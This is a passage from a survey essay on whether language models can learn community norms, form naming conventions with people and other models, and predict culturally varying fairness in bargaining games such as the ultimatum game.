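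The newcomer did not learn the rule from a record of the last ten debates alone, even when a Claude Sonnet model generated its messages. Adding a separate step to adapt the message to the community's norm helped considerably, although the results varied greatly between rules. This fits the results of Liu and colleagues, whose most successful learners had both a record of the conversation and an instruction to work out norms from it.

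But the newcomers often copied too much. Wynn and colleagues gave the established members personal habits that had no effect on who could take part. For example, the rule might be to include a smiley face, while one member also wrote everything in lowercase and the other used exclamation marks everywhere. Newcomers that followed the rule better also copied more of these habits. They could have ruled out lowercase as part of the rule by comparing the two members, because the other member used normal capitalization and nobody excluded it.

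Giving the habits a drawback didn't help. The researchers limited replies to 200 words and introduced habits such as writing a sonnet before answering. The version that had done best, which used Gemma 4 31B, then lost more than half its accuracy and followed the rule less than half as often as before. Preschool children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models. The newcomer has to do an errand in a simulated place, such as a café, among five to nine other agents. A hidden norm might forbid one of the doors or require people to queue in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks it gets a red X that everybody can see. After 200 time steps, the newcomer does new errands, guided only by its final statement of the norm.

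Claude Opus 5 finished its errands without breaking the norm 55.3 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 90.7 percent when the researchers told it the norm, so the hard part was working out the norm. People reached 88 percent, counting only the best performance on each norm. The models' learning carried over well, since Opus 5 still scored 51.3 percent when the norm applied in a different place.

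These models were less prone to copying. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had mastered by giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit, and the model never mistook the habit for the norm. The red X may partly explain the difference from the debates, where a newcomer gets only silence and has to guess what it did wrong.

The models were weak at learning from other people. Their statements of the norm improved most after their own violations, less after they saw someone else get a red X, and hardly at all after they saw people comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that nobody was allowed to move within six squares of someone from another group. It continued to state this rule while other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, and revised it only after getting a red X itself. A learner like Oldenburg and Tan's would have dropped the rule almost at once, but that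 kind of learner starts with a list of candidate norms, whereas a language model has to generate them.

People in the experiment said they relied mainly on watching others, or on a mix of watching and making their own mistakes. A model that has to make mistakes to learn will offend someone in every new community first. Li and colleagues tried to correct this by fine-tuning a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke the norm. Its success rate on norms it had not trained on rose from zero to 13.7 percent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

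## Can models and people form a new convention together?

The newcomers in the previous section all joined groups that already had a convention. Sometimes no convention exists yet, and the parties have to make one. Two colleagues who keep discussing an odd-looking chart may at first describe it at length and later just call it "the camel". The name works only because each expects the other to know what it refers to. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how such names arise by having two people repeatedly describe unfamiliar pictures to each other.

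### Describing figures that have no names

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, ran this experiment with people and with GPT-5. Both players saw the same ten tangrams, vaguely human figures made of triangles and other simple shapes. The director described one, the matcher picked the figure that seemed to fit, and both then saw whether the choice was right. They swapped roles after every round and played 50 rounds, so each figure came up five times. Nobody told the 109 human participants whether their partner was a person or a model.

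| | Accuracy, first ten rounds | Accuracy, last ten rounds | Words per description, first ten rounds | Words per description, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| **Two copies of GPT-5** | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| **A person and GPT-5** | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 |

Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy, so even the mixed pairs understood each other to some extent. But they ended up less accurate than human pairs had been at the start.

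People mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", while copies of GPT-5 mostly listed shapes and their positions. In mixed pairs, the person often proposed a short name that the model didn't adopt. Directors usually reused more of a description if it had worked last time than if it had failed. GPT-5 did this when its partner was a copy of itself, but showed no significant difference when its partner was a person.

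*From partners to populations* (2021), a mathematical account of how such names form, suggests why only the people's messages became much shorter. In its model, a speaker weighs the chance of being understood against the effort of speaking. Suppose being understood earns 1 point and each word used subtracts 0.01. At first, a matcher understands a 20-word description 90 percent of the time and a two-word name 40 percent of the time. The description is worth 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 and the name 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38, so the director gives the description. After a few successes, the matcher has learned which words go with the figure and understands the name 88 percent of the time. The name is now worth 0.86, so the director switches to it. Without the deduction for each word, the director would keep using the description, which would score 0.90 to the name's 0.88. People have a reason to be brief that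 GPT-5 lacks, because they get tired of typing.

### Short messages were not enough

The mixed pairs might have failed only because GPT-5's descriptions were too long. Jones and colleagues tested this in a second experiment by prompting GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. A description that began as "leaping dancer" followed by a list of details would end as just "leaping dancer".

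In GPT-5's games with people, messages were now about as short as those of human pairs and contained a similar share of analogies. Accuracy improved somewhat but was still well below that of human pairs, and the mixed pairs still reused fewer words from one description of a figure to the next. With the new style, 59 percent of participants paired with GPT-5 thought their partner was human, compared with 84 percent of those paired with a person.

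This rules out message length as the main cause. GPT-5 is also able to settle on a short name, since two copies with the same prompt were brief, consistent and very accurate. Jones and colleagues conclude that the ability to form a convention belongs to a pair rather than an individual, and that partners must start with compatible ways of seeing the figures. For example, if GPT-5 takes a raised arm for a wing, a copy will probably do the same, so "the bird" works for both, but a person who sees that figure as a dancer will pick a different one.

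However, the experiment did not test that explanation directly. GPT-5 might also be poor at interpreting what people write, regardless of how they see the figures. The researchers had refined the prompt by watching copies of GPT-5 play each other, so the prompt may have suited games between copies better than games with people.

### Why other experiments gave different results

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, found that even copies of a model failed.

 

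In one experiment, a director described twelve baskets one at a time, and a matcher had to put them in the same order. The partners could chat freely and kept the same roles for four rounds. Human pairs improved from 80 percent accuracy to over 90. Two copies of GPT-5.2 working together fell from 92 percent to 77. Pairs with a GPT-5.2 director and a human matcher began at 85 percent and lost about 15 percentage points a round, partly because the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or added new details to descriptions that had already worked.

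Members of both teams then looked for the cause of the disagreement. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) had copies of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 play five rounds of the basket game with one of two prompts. One prompt asked them to be informative but concise, and the other explicitly told them to shorten their descriptions each round. Both models stayed wordy with the first prompt. With the second, GPT-5.5 went from using 59 descriptive words for all twelve baskets in the first round to 33 in the fifth, and was still 97.5 percent accurate.

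The prompt therefore explains the difference in length, but not why accuracy fell in the earlier basket study, since this time accuracy stayed high with either prompt. Memory is a likelier cause, because the earlier study didn't show the models the pictures from previous rounds again, whereas the new one kept them in view, as Jones and colleagues had done. The new study had no human players, so we can't tell from it whether better memory would help a person and a model playing together.

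Training can do more than prompting to help a model form conventions with people. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Gemma 3, write four descriptions of a picture, and a second model guess the picture from each. They then trained Gemma to prefer the shortest description that had worked over any that was longer or had failed. In later games with human listeners, its descriptions of photographs became 41 percent shorter as the game went on, while the listeners' success rose by about 15 percent. With tangrams, the descriptions became 29 percent shorter and success rose by 27 percent. Both parts of the preference mattered, since a model trained only for success wrote slightly longer messages over time, and one trained only for brevity did little better than chance in tests with a simulated listener.

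These results show that a person and a model can arrive at short names that both use correctly. But the game was easier than the one Jones and colleagues used, with four pictures instead of ten. The model also gave all the names while the person only clicked, so the model never had to understand a name that the person had made up. For the tangram games, Vaduguru and colleagues had also used people's descriptions of tangrams to train the part of Gemma that processes images. This may have helped the model see the figures more as people do, which Jones and colleagues suspect GPT-5 could not.

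### Copies agree before they have met

When two people both call a figure "the dancer" after twenty rounds of a game, they probably settled on the name together, but two copies of a model might have used the same words without ever playing together. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* by creating artificial pairs of players from separate games. They matched a round from one game with a round from another in which different players described the same figure at about the same stage.

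Among people, real partners were far more likely than made-up ones to use the same expressions. Among copies of GPT-5, there was almost no difference. On average, 97.9 percent of messages in real pairs contained a shared expression, compared with 98.2 percent in made-up pairs. The copies' history together evidently had little effect on their agreement.

The measure may miss some learning, because GPT-5's messages were about eight times as long as people's and almost any two of them would share something. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, pairs of copies of the same model improved from 56 to 99 percent, which they could hardly have done without using information from earlier rounds. Copies can probably learn from feedback which description refers to which figure, but they start with so much in common that they have little to negotiate.

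Different models have less in common than copies of the same model. When Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro in the first basket study, accuracy fell to 50 percent by the fourth round, whichever model was the director. They ran each combination at most twice, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that testing a model with copies of itself overestimates how well it will work with other partners.

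The conventions human partners form can also carry over to things they haven't discussed. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025), 151 pairs of people separately described a set of tangrams, played the naming game with other tangrams, and then described the first set again. Partners' descriptions of the first set, which they had never discussed, became slightly more alike, especially for figures that resembled the ones in the game. Similarly, two colleagues who have settled on "the camel" for one chart can each guess what the other will call the next chart with two humps.

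### Choosing alike without talking

People can sometimes coordinate without any history together. If two strangers win a prize for naming the same number between 1 and 100, many choose 1, 50 or 100, because those numbers stand out as focal points. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether models have focal points too, and measured agreement with the *coordination index*. This is the probability that two different members of a group, picked at random, have made the same choice:

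CI = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of choosers and *m*ⱼ is the number who chose option *j*. Suppose ten people call heads or tails, and six say heads while four say tails. The index is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9) = 42/90, or about 0.47. If all ten had agreed, the index would be 1.

Agreement is harder when there are more options, so the researchers also multiply the index by the number of options. Random choice then gives 1 on average. The ten people score 2 × 0.467 ≈ 0.93, so their six-to-four split is no better than chance. If they had split the same way over two of five options, they would have scored 2.33, more than twice the chance average.

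Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the questions from an earlier study of about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and concentrated on seven open ones. Participants in that study either just picked an answer, guessed what someone else would pick, or tried to match someone else. When just picking, the models agreed with one another more than people did. When trying to match, they were about as good as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People used cultural associations that the models missed, while the models tended to choose whichever option was central in some way.

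Asking the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to or above the human level. Asking for the most salient option, or listing several kinds of salience for them to consider, had little effect. Longer reasoning didn't help and sometimes made results worse. One model wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the list.

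Models that agree strongly with one another may still fail to match people. Suppose nine of ten models call tails and one calls heads, which gives them an index of 0.8. If six of ten people call heads, a random person and a random model match with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. The models also agreed strongly when they were merely picking and nobody had asked them to coordinate, which suggests that part of their success comes from being alike. Models from the same family agreed even more.

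### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

A pair can settle on a name by talking, but the members of a society have to settle on the same one even though most of them never meet. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied this with the *naming game* in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. In each interaction, the program picks two of 24 LLM agents at random, and each chooses one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt shows each agent its last five interactions, but doesn't mention that it belongs to a group or offer any reward for agreement across the group.

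All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama. With every model, the group ended up using a single letter. Groups of 200 agents and groups with 26 names to choose from did too. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that newer groups of models, when they converged, did so 2 to 28 times as fast as simple simulated agents.

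The letters did not all have the same chance of winning, even when individual agents had no preference. The researchers traced this in a game with only two letters, Q and M:

1. *First choice.* Agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time over 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference.
2. *Second choice.* Agents nearly always kept a letter that had matched and changed one that hadn't. Overall, the two letters were still about equally common.
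3. *Third choice.* A bias appeared. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85 percent of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Taking the likeliest histories together, M's share was 56 percent.

After that, agents encountered and matched on M more often, so they chose it more often. Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias*. A developer who tested single agents with no history would not have found it.

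They then tested how easily a group gives up an established letter. They added *committed* agents, which always use the other letter, and increased their number until everyone else switched. The share needed ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group favoured. Groups based on Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. A similar experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25 percent.

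### Had the models read about the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that none of this need be spontaneous. They object that the program narrows an agent's options to the last matching letter, which makes further matches trivial. Their main point is that the models' training data includes the literature on coordination games, so the models may be reproducing its results. They gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked what it resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the move as the best response to a match. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

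In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue that the update rule is a standard part of the game and that the puzzle is how pairs that have settled on different letters come to agree. They also asked the models whether they were playing one opponent or a whole population, and every model answered one opponent. If agents followed the advice to stick with their first successful letter, the group would not reach agreement, because different pairs succeed with different letters. If agents were repeating a pattern of convergence they remembered, a committed minority should not be able to change their choice.

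The published choices support the reply on the first point. After one match on Q and then a mismatch, Llama 3.1 switched to M 94 percent of the time, so neither the program nor the model's own advice had forced it to keep choosing Q.

The committed minority is weaker evidence against recall. Suppose agents know only to keep their letter after a match and switch to their partner's after a mismatch. When an ordinary agent using Q meets one using M, they swap letters, so the number of agents using each stays the same and the group never converges. But a committed agent that always plays M switches every Q user it meets to M, so even one would eventually convert the whole group. Models could easily have picked up this simple rule from their training text. It would explain why a committed minority can win, but not why groups agree without one.

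Barrie and Törnberg have shown that the experiment cannot establish whether models worked out for themselves how to coordinate, but not that the outcome was in the training text. The literature on coordination games gives no reason to expect M to beat Q, or the winning letter to differ between models. Barrie and Törnberg point out that people who have studied economics also reach equilibrium more often in coordination games, but the conventions those people form are still conventions. The source of the agents' strategy matters little for predicting what a group of them will do. It matters more for claims that the agents understand one another's expectations, which the naming game does not establish.

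### Could a popular model change human conventions?

The experiment in which one agent in 48 overturned a convention does not show that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could change how people greet each other or word an invitation. All the agents were models, and no study described here put people and models together in a naming game. The 2 percent figure also applies to only one model and one weakly held letter. The letters had no history, whereas people learn greetings from their families, and others may disapprove if they drop them.

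There are still reasons to take the possibility seriously. A chatbot may adopt the user's wording within a conversation, but unless it keeps notes, it starts the next one with its old habits. Across many conversations, it may therefore act like a committed agent. How often people meet the alternative also matters in the naming game, and a single model could account for a quarter of someone's correspondence without making up a quarter of the population. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that in mixed groups of models, the stronger model's convention tended to take over.

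People adapt to models in some settings. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), people and GPT-4.1 arranged patterned puzzle pieces together. The model's output sometimes included a piece's identification number, which was at first visible only to the model, and some participants then began giving instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". The model kept using "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have been enough.

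Those participants would be unlikely to call a puzzle piece ID0 when talking to a friend. People often use a name only with the partner they made it with, so a habit they pick up from a chatbot may never reach their dealings with one another. A model is more likely to influence those dealings by drafting what people send each other. If a model writes invitations for thousands of hosts and always includes a time for guests to leave, the guests will see this as something hosts do. Some may start to expect it, and a host who writes her own invitation may then add a leaving time because she thinks her guests expect one.

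## What makes an offer fair, and why do societies answer differently?

People who divide money care which convention they end up with, unlike the agents in the naming game, for whom any letter is as good as another. In the bicycle sale, the buyer and seller have a surplus of 100 euros to share. Suppose each writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 euros or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, the sale falls through and both get nothing.

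A buyer who expects the seller to demand 70 should demand 30, since 31 would lose the sale and 29 would give away a euro. A seller who expects the buyer to demand 30 should demand 70. These demands form an equilibrium, but so do 50 and 50, 99 and 1, and every other pair that adds up to 100. Self-interest gives each party a reason to claim whatever the other leaves, but it doesn't determine how much that is.

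### How a division becomes customary

Conventionalists hold that "fair" is roughly our name for the division people have come to expect. They still have to explain why so many people expect equal shares. *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993), by the economist H. Peyton Young, offers an explanation. In its model, buyers and sellers hear about a sample of recent bargains, make the demand that would do best against that sample, and occasionally make a mistake. Suppose custom gives sellers 70 and buyers 30, and demands change in steps of 10.

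- *When sellers give way.* If a share *p* of the buyers a seller has heard about demanded 40, demanding 70 is worth 70(1 − *p*) to her, while 60 is safe. She lowers her demand once *p* is above 1/7, or about 14 percent.
- *When buyers give way.* If a share *p* of sellers demanded 80, demanding 30 is worth 30(1 − *p*) to a buyer, while 20 is safe. He lowers his demand only once *p* is above 1/3.

Moving the custom away from equality therefore takes a much longer run of greedy sellers than the short run of ambitious buyers that can move it towards equality. At an equal split, either side gives way only if more than a fifth of the other side demands 60. In the long run, random mistakes tend to bring the population to equal shares and keep it there. This assumes that both sides value money the same way and hear about the same number of bargains. If one side hears about more bargains, a few mistakes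 are less likely to mislead it, and it ends up with more than half.

In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms studied populations in which successful demands spread. Equal division often takes over, but a population can also stay at unequal demands. Suppose two thirds of people demand 40 and one third demand 60. Those who demand 40 always get it. Those who demand 60 succeed only against partners who demand 40, so they average 60 × 2/3 = 40. Someone who demanded 50 would also succeed only against those partners and would average about 33, so equal division can't spread, although everyone would get 50 if everyone demanded it. Skyrms found that equal division is more likely to take over if people tend to meet others who make the same demand.

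Binmore turned the idea into a general theory in *Natural Justice* (2005). He argues that fairness norms evolved because they let people settle on one of the many equilibria of social life without fighting over which one.

### Conventions that are stable and unfair

In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), Cailin O'Connor shows how easily a stable convention can favour one group. Suppose people can tell hill people from valley people, and when the two divide 100, the valley person demands 60 and the hill person 40. A hill person who demands 50 gets nothing, because the demands then add up to more than 100. Unlike in Skyrms's mixed population, no money is wasted, and neither side gains by changing its demand while the other keeps to the convention.

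The smaller group can end up worse off just because it is smaller, even though nobody in the model is prejudiced. Suppose hill people are a tenth of the population and people meet at random. Hill people learn faster how the other group behaves, because nine in ten of a hill person's bargains are with valley people, while only one in ten of a valley person's are with hill people. If valley people at first demand 40, 50 and 60 equally often, a hill person who demands 40 gets 40, one who demands 50 gets 50 × 2/3 = 33 on average, and one who demands 60 gets 60 × 1/3 = 20 on average. Hill people soon settle on 40, and valley people later discover that they can get 60.

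Both sides expect exactly what they get, so calling this outcome unfair requires a standard other than their expectations. Many philosophers think there is one. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that just principles are the ones people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Someone who did not know whether she came from the hills or the valley would have good reason to prefer equal shares. A conventionalist can answer that the hill people are appealing to another convention when they complain, such as the equal shares that valley people give one another. But then the hill people would no longer have grounds for complaint if valley people started dividing unequally among themselves too, which seems wrong.

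O'Connor's example makes it hard to argue that a fair offer is simply the expected one. Convention may still settle much of what counts as fair when the parties differ in need, effort or risk and no division is obviously equal. A model advising a hill person can learn from past bargains that she will probably get 40, but it should not infer from them that 40 is fair.

### Why the better offer depends on who might refuse

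In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. They split the money that way if the responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise. Responders who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest amount possible.

Now suppose the sum is 100 units and responders in two invented societies refuse at different rates:

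| | Refuse an offer of 20 | Refuse an offer of 40 | Proposer expects from offering 20 | Proposer expects from offering 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First society** | 60% | 5% | 80 × 0.40 = 32 | 60 × 0.95 = 57 |
| **Second society** | 5% | 0% | 80 × 0.95 = 76 | 60 × 1.00 = 60 |

A proposer who wants only money should offer 40 in the first society and 20 in the second. Someone who moved from the second to the first and kept offering 20 would lose 25 units a game on average. If everyone accepts 40, offering 20 earns more on average if fewer than a quarter of responders refuse it.

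University students behave more like the first society. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, summarise earlier experiments in which students' most common offer was half and their average offer was 40 to 45 percent. Students refused offers of 20 percent about half the time. In a commentary published with the paper, Binmore notes that any division can be an equilibrium of this game as well. If responders would refuse anything below 40 percent, proposers do best to offer 40, and responders lose money by their policy only when somebody offers less.

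### Fifteen small-scale societies

Henrich and colleagues wanted to know whether the students' behaviour was universal. Twelve field researchers ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries. The players were anonymous to each other, played once, and divided at least a day's local wages. These are nine of the societies:

| Society | Average offer | Most common offer | Refusals |
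|---|---|---|---|
| **Lamalera (Indonesia)** | 57% | 50% | 4 of 20 (invented offers) |
| **Aché (Paraguay)** | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 |
| **Orma (Kenya)** | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 |
| **Au (Papua New Guinea)** | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 |
| **Gnau (Papua New Guinea)** | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 |
| **Tsimane (Bolivia)** | 37% | 50% | 0 of 70 |
| **Hadza (Tanzania)** | 33% | 20% | 13 of 55 |
| **Machiguenga (Peru)** | 26% | 15% | 1 of 21 |
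| **Quichua (Ecuador)** | 25% | 25% | 0 of 14 |

No society's proposers commonly offered the smallest possible amount. The Hadza were a little like the first invented society, since they refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20 percent or less. The Tsimane were like the second, since nearly half of their offers were 30 percent or less and nobody refused one.

The Au and Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below it. Responders who cared only about money, or who only resented getting less than the proposer, would accept any offer above half. Henrich and colleagues suggest that the refusals reflect everyday gift-giving. In much of Melanesia, someone who accepts a gift, even an unwanted one, owes a return that the giver can demand later, at an inconvenient time or in the form of political support. Until the debt is paid, the receiver ranks below the giver, so people often refuse very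 large gifts. The game's anonymous, one-time offers created no such debt, but the players may have treated them like everyday gifts.

Other results also resemble everyday practice. Aché hunters often leave their catch outside the camp for others to find, and the camp shares it equally. The Hadza also share meat, but largely because they fear gossip and exclusion. Many complain about sharing, and some hunters wait until dark to sneak meat into their shelters. The Aché offered nearly half and the Hadza a third, a difference that a newcomer would not be helped to predict by knowing only that foragers share food.

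### Fear of refusal, or a sense of what is due?

Proposers in the ultimatum game may make large offers only because they expect responders to refuse small ones. The dictator game removes this motive, because the other player can't refuse. In the dictator game, the Orma gave 31 percent on average, the Hadza 20 percent and the Tsimane 32 percent. These amounts are 70, 60 and 86 percent, respectively, of what they offered in the ultimatum game, so fear of refusal seems to explain less than half of their offers.

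A second comparison is between the Quichua and their neighbours the Achuar, who often intermarry. The researcher paired players from the two groups at random, so proposers in both groups faced the same chance of refusal. The Achuar still offered 43 percent on average, and the Quichua 25 percent. The sample was small, with only 14 and 15 proposers, but the result suggests that the groups brought different expectations or different ideas of a proper share to the same situation.

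One reason for caution, which Gerd and Thalia Gigerenzer note in another commentary, is that the players were anonymous to each other but not to the researcher, who handed out the money and recorded every choice. A player who gives away a third of the money in the dictator game may want to look generous to the researcher.

Some of the resentment that leads people to refuse offers may be older than any convention. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, also commenting on the paper, report that capuchin monkeys and chimpanzees sometimes refuse food they would normally take if a companion gets something better. But the animal that got the better food hardly ever shared it. If people are similar, they may need less teaching to dislike getting less than others than to give others their share.

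People also have to recognise which convention a new situation calls for. The Orma played a third game, in which each player could contribute to a common pot that the researcher enlarged and divided equally. They immediately named it after the *harambee*, a collection for a school or road in which richer households are expected to give more. Richer players did give more in this game, but not in the ultimatum game, which nobody had connected with the harambee. This difference is hard to explain by how generous the Orma are in general.

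### Markets and shared work

Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies on two scales. One was how much people's livelihood depends on cooperating with others outside the immediate family. The other combined involvement in markets with the size of settlements and the complexity of political life. Offers were higher where either rank was higher, and the fitted equation is

average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × cooperation + 0.012 × market integration

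The Machiguenga, who rarely work with people outside the family, score 1 and 4.5, which gives a predicted offer of 34 percent. The whale hunters of Lamalera go to sea in large crews and score 7 and 9, which gives 52 percent. The actual average offers were 26 and 57 percent, so the equation predicts the right order but understates the difference.

The two scales together explained 47 percent of the variation between societies. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001), the project's first report, gave a figure of 68 percent, based on a simpler measure of market integration and slightly different data.

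One proposed explanation is that people who trade a lot get used to dealing fairly with strangers. But people who traded more generally did not make higher offers than their neighbours. Among the Tsimane, a person's village predicted their offer, while the village's distance from the nearest market town did not. Trade may change a whole community's expectations, which individuals then follow whether or not they trade. It is also possible that trade has little to do with it and something else about these societies explains their offers.

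The researchers also made the rankings themselves. They stood in a line and changed places until each was satisfied with their position relative to their neighbours. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that this was subjective and that they can't tell whether markets lead to higher offers or the reverse. In their commentary, Randolph Grace and Simon Kemp found that people in countries with higher social spending refused more offers, but observed that they could have explained the opposite result almost as easily. If people in market societies had made lower offers, someone would surely have suggested that trade makes people selfish.

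### How far can we trust the field experiments?

Anthropologists working in remote places could not follow identical procedures. The highest average offer, from Lamalera, comes from 19 people who divided packs of cigarettes instead of money, because the researcher did not want the game to look like gambling. The Gigerenzers point out that people tend to share cigarettes anyway. Responders there saw offers that the researcher had invented, so their refusals don't show how they would have treated their neighbours' real offers.

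The Aché result raises a more serious doubt. To explain the rules, the researcher compared the game to how the Aché share the fat of a hunted animal. Henrich and colleagues later suggested that Aché proposers offered so much because they saw the money as something like a catch, but the researcher's comparison may have led them to see it that way.

Different procedures can't explain all the variation between societies, however. One researcher used the same instructions with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche of Chile and students in Los Angeles, and their average offers were 26, 34 and 48 percent. In most experiments with students, changing the procedure had made much smaller differences than these. So the contrast between the Machiguenga and the students is probably real, but the exact positions of Lamalera and the Aché are less certain.

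Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991), in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, had dealt with this problem better by running both a two-person bargaining game and a market with several participants in each city. Market behaviour moved to the same equilibrium everywhere, but bargaining differed between countries. If translation, currency or the experimenter had caused the difference, market behaviour should have differed too. Roth and colleagues therefore tentatively attributed the difference to culture. The differences were modest compared with those Henrich and colleagues later found.

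Students may differ more in how they punish than in what they offer. In a commentary, Simon Gächter, Benedikt Herrmann and Christian Thöni describe games in which students in Zurich and in Samara, Russia, contributed to a common fund. When players could pay to punish one another, average contributions rose from 8.5 to 16.2 in Zurich but only from 10.4 to 11.5 in Samara. Players in Samara punished generous contributors about four times as heavily as players in Zurich did. An observer who saw only the games without punishment would have missed this difference.

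### Giving a language model a cultural profile

González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, tried to reproduce such differences with what they call *synthetic cultural agents*. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) For each of six societies, a program searched the web and GPT-4 wrote a cultural profile from the results. The researchers then told GPT-3.5 to answer as a representative member of that society. For each whole-dollar share of ten dollars, from zero to ten, they asked it 100 times whether it would offer that amount and 100 times whether it would accept it.

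The profiles changed the answers more than chance would explain, and González Bonorino and colleagues conclude that the agents qualitatively resemble the real populations. Their published counts only partly support this conclusion. Five of the six societies also took part in the field experiments. The second column below weights each offer by how often the agent agreed to make it.

| Society | Average offer, people | Average offer, agent | Refusals of 20%, agent | Refusals of 50%, agent |
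|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aché** | 48% | 55% | 71% | 39% |
| **Orma** | 44% | 58% | 74% | 46% |
| **Tsimane** | 37% | 56% | 63% | 41% |
| **Hadza** | 33% | 55% | 86% | 17% |
| **Machiguenga** | 26% | 57% | 58% | 43% |

The people's average offers span 22 percentage points, while the agents' span only about four. The synthetic Machiguenga are slightly more generous than the synthetic Aché, whereas the real Machiguenga offered about half as much as the real Aché. This is an extreme case of the flattening that Eriksson and colleagues found in the ninety-society survey. The agents got one contrast right, since the synthetic Hadza refused low offers more often than the synthetic Tsimane and Machiguenga. But the real Aché and Tsimane refused no offers, while their synthetic counterparts refused about four in ten equal splits.

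One agent's explanation suggests what went wrong. A synthetic Hadza agent refused six dollars out of ten, saying that getting more than the proposer would violate Hadza egalitarianism. Web pages about the Hadza often praise their sharing and give less prominence to the hunters who sneak meat home after dark to avoid sharing it. The agent's profile evidently repeated the praise.

The published results were online long before OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, so the model may have been recalling them, a possibility Barrie and Törnberg also raised about the naming game. It clearly was not reproducing the exact figures, because it had the Machiguenga offer more than half, which contradicts the published results. The contrast in refusals is harder to interpret. It could come from reasoning about the profiles, from partial recall of summaries of the experiments, or from a web page about the experiments that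 was included in a profile. González Bonorino and colleagues did not test for recall and checked the agents only against published results. They also seem to have swapped the Orma's averages for two games. They give 31 percent for the ultimatum game and 40 to 50 percent for the dictator game, while Henrich and colleagues reported 44 percent for the ultimatum game and 31 percent for the dictator game.

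González Bonorino and colleagues propose a better test, which is to run the agents before anyone has done the experiment with people. Their sixth society, the Yanomami of the Amazon, would allow this, since the researchers knew of no such experiments there. The synthetic Yanomami rarely agreed to offer anything and refused most low offers. If the real Yanomami did the same, recall of published results could not explain the match.

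Researchers could also test understanding by changing the reason behind a practice. They could describe an invented society in which gifts create debts, and ask whether someone there would accept 70 units out of 100. They could then add that an elder has publicly cancelled all debts from the game, and ask again. A model that understood why the Gnau refuse large offers should predict fewer refusals after the announcement, while one that had only learned that people in Papua New Guinea refuse such offers would have no basis for an answer. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current models might well pass.

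The choice of benchmark can also hide such differences. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) cite Henrich and colleagues among their evidence for how people play the ultimatum game, but set the human norm for a "fair" player at exactly 50 percent. A model that made the Gnau's most common offer would then count as deviating from human behaviour.

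## What do negotiation benchmarks show about models' grasp of fairness?

Negotiation benchmarks are closer than the ultimatum game to the bargaining that people might hand over to a model. In the ultimatum game, the responder can only accept or refuse, whereas buyers and sellers usually talk, make counter-offers and sometimes walk away. Current benchmarks build on Deal or No Deal? (2017) and CaSiNo (2021), two collections of conversations in which people divided items, and on NegotiationArena (2024), in which language models bargained with each other.

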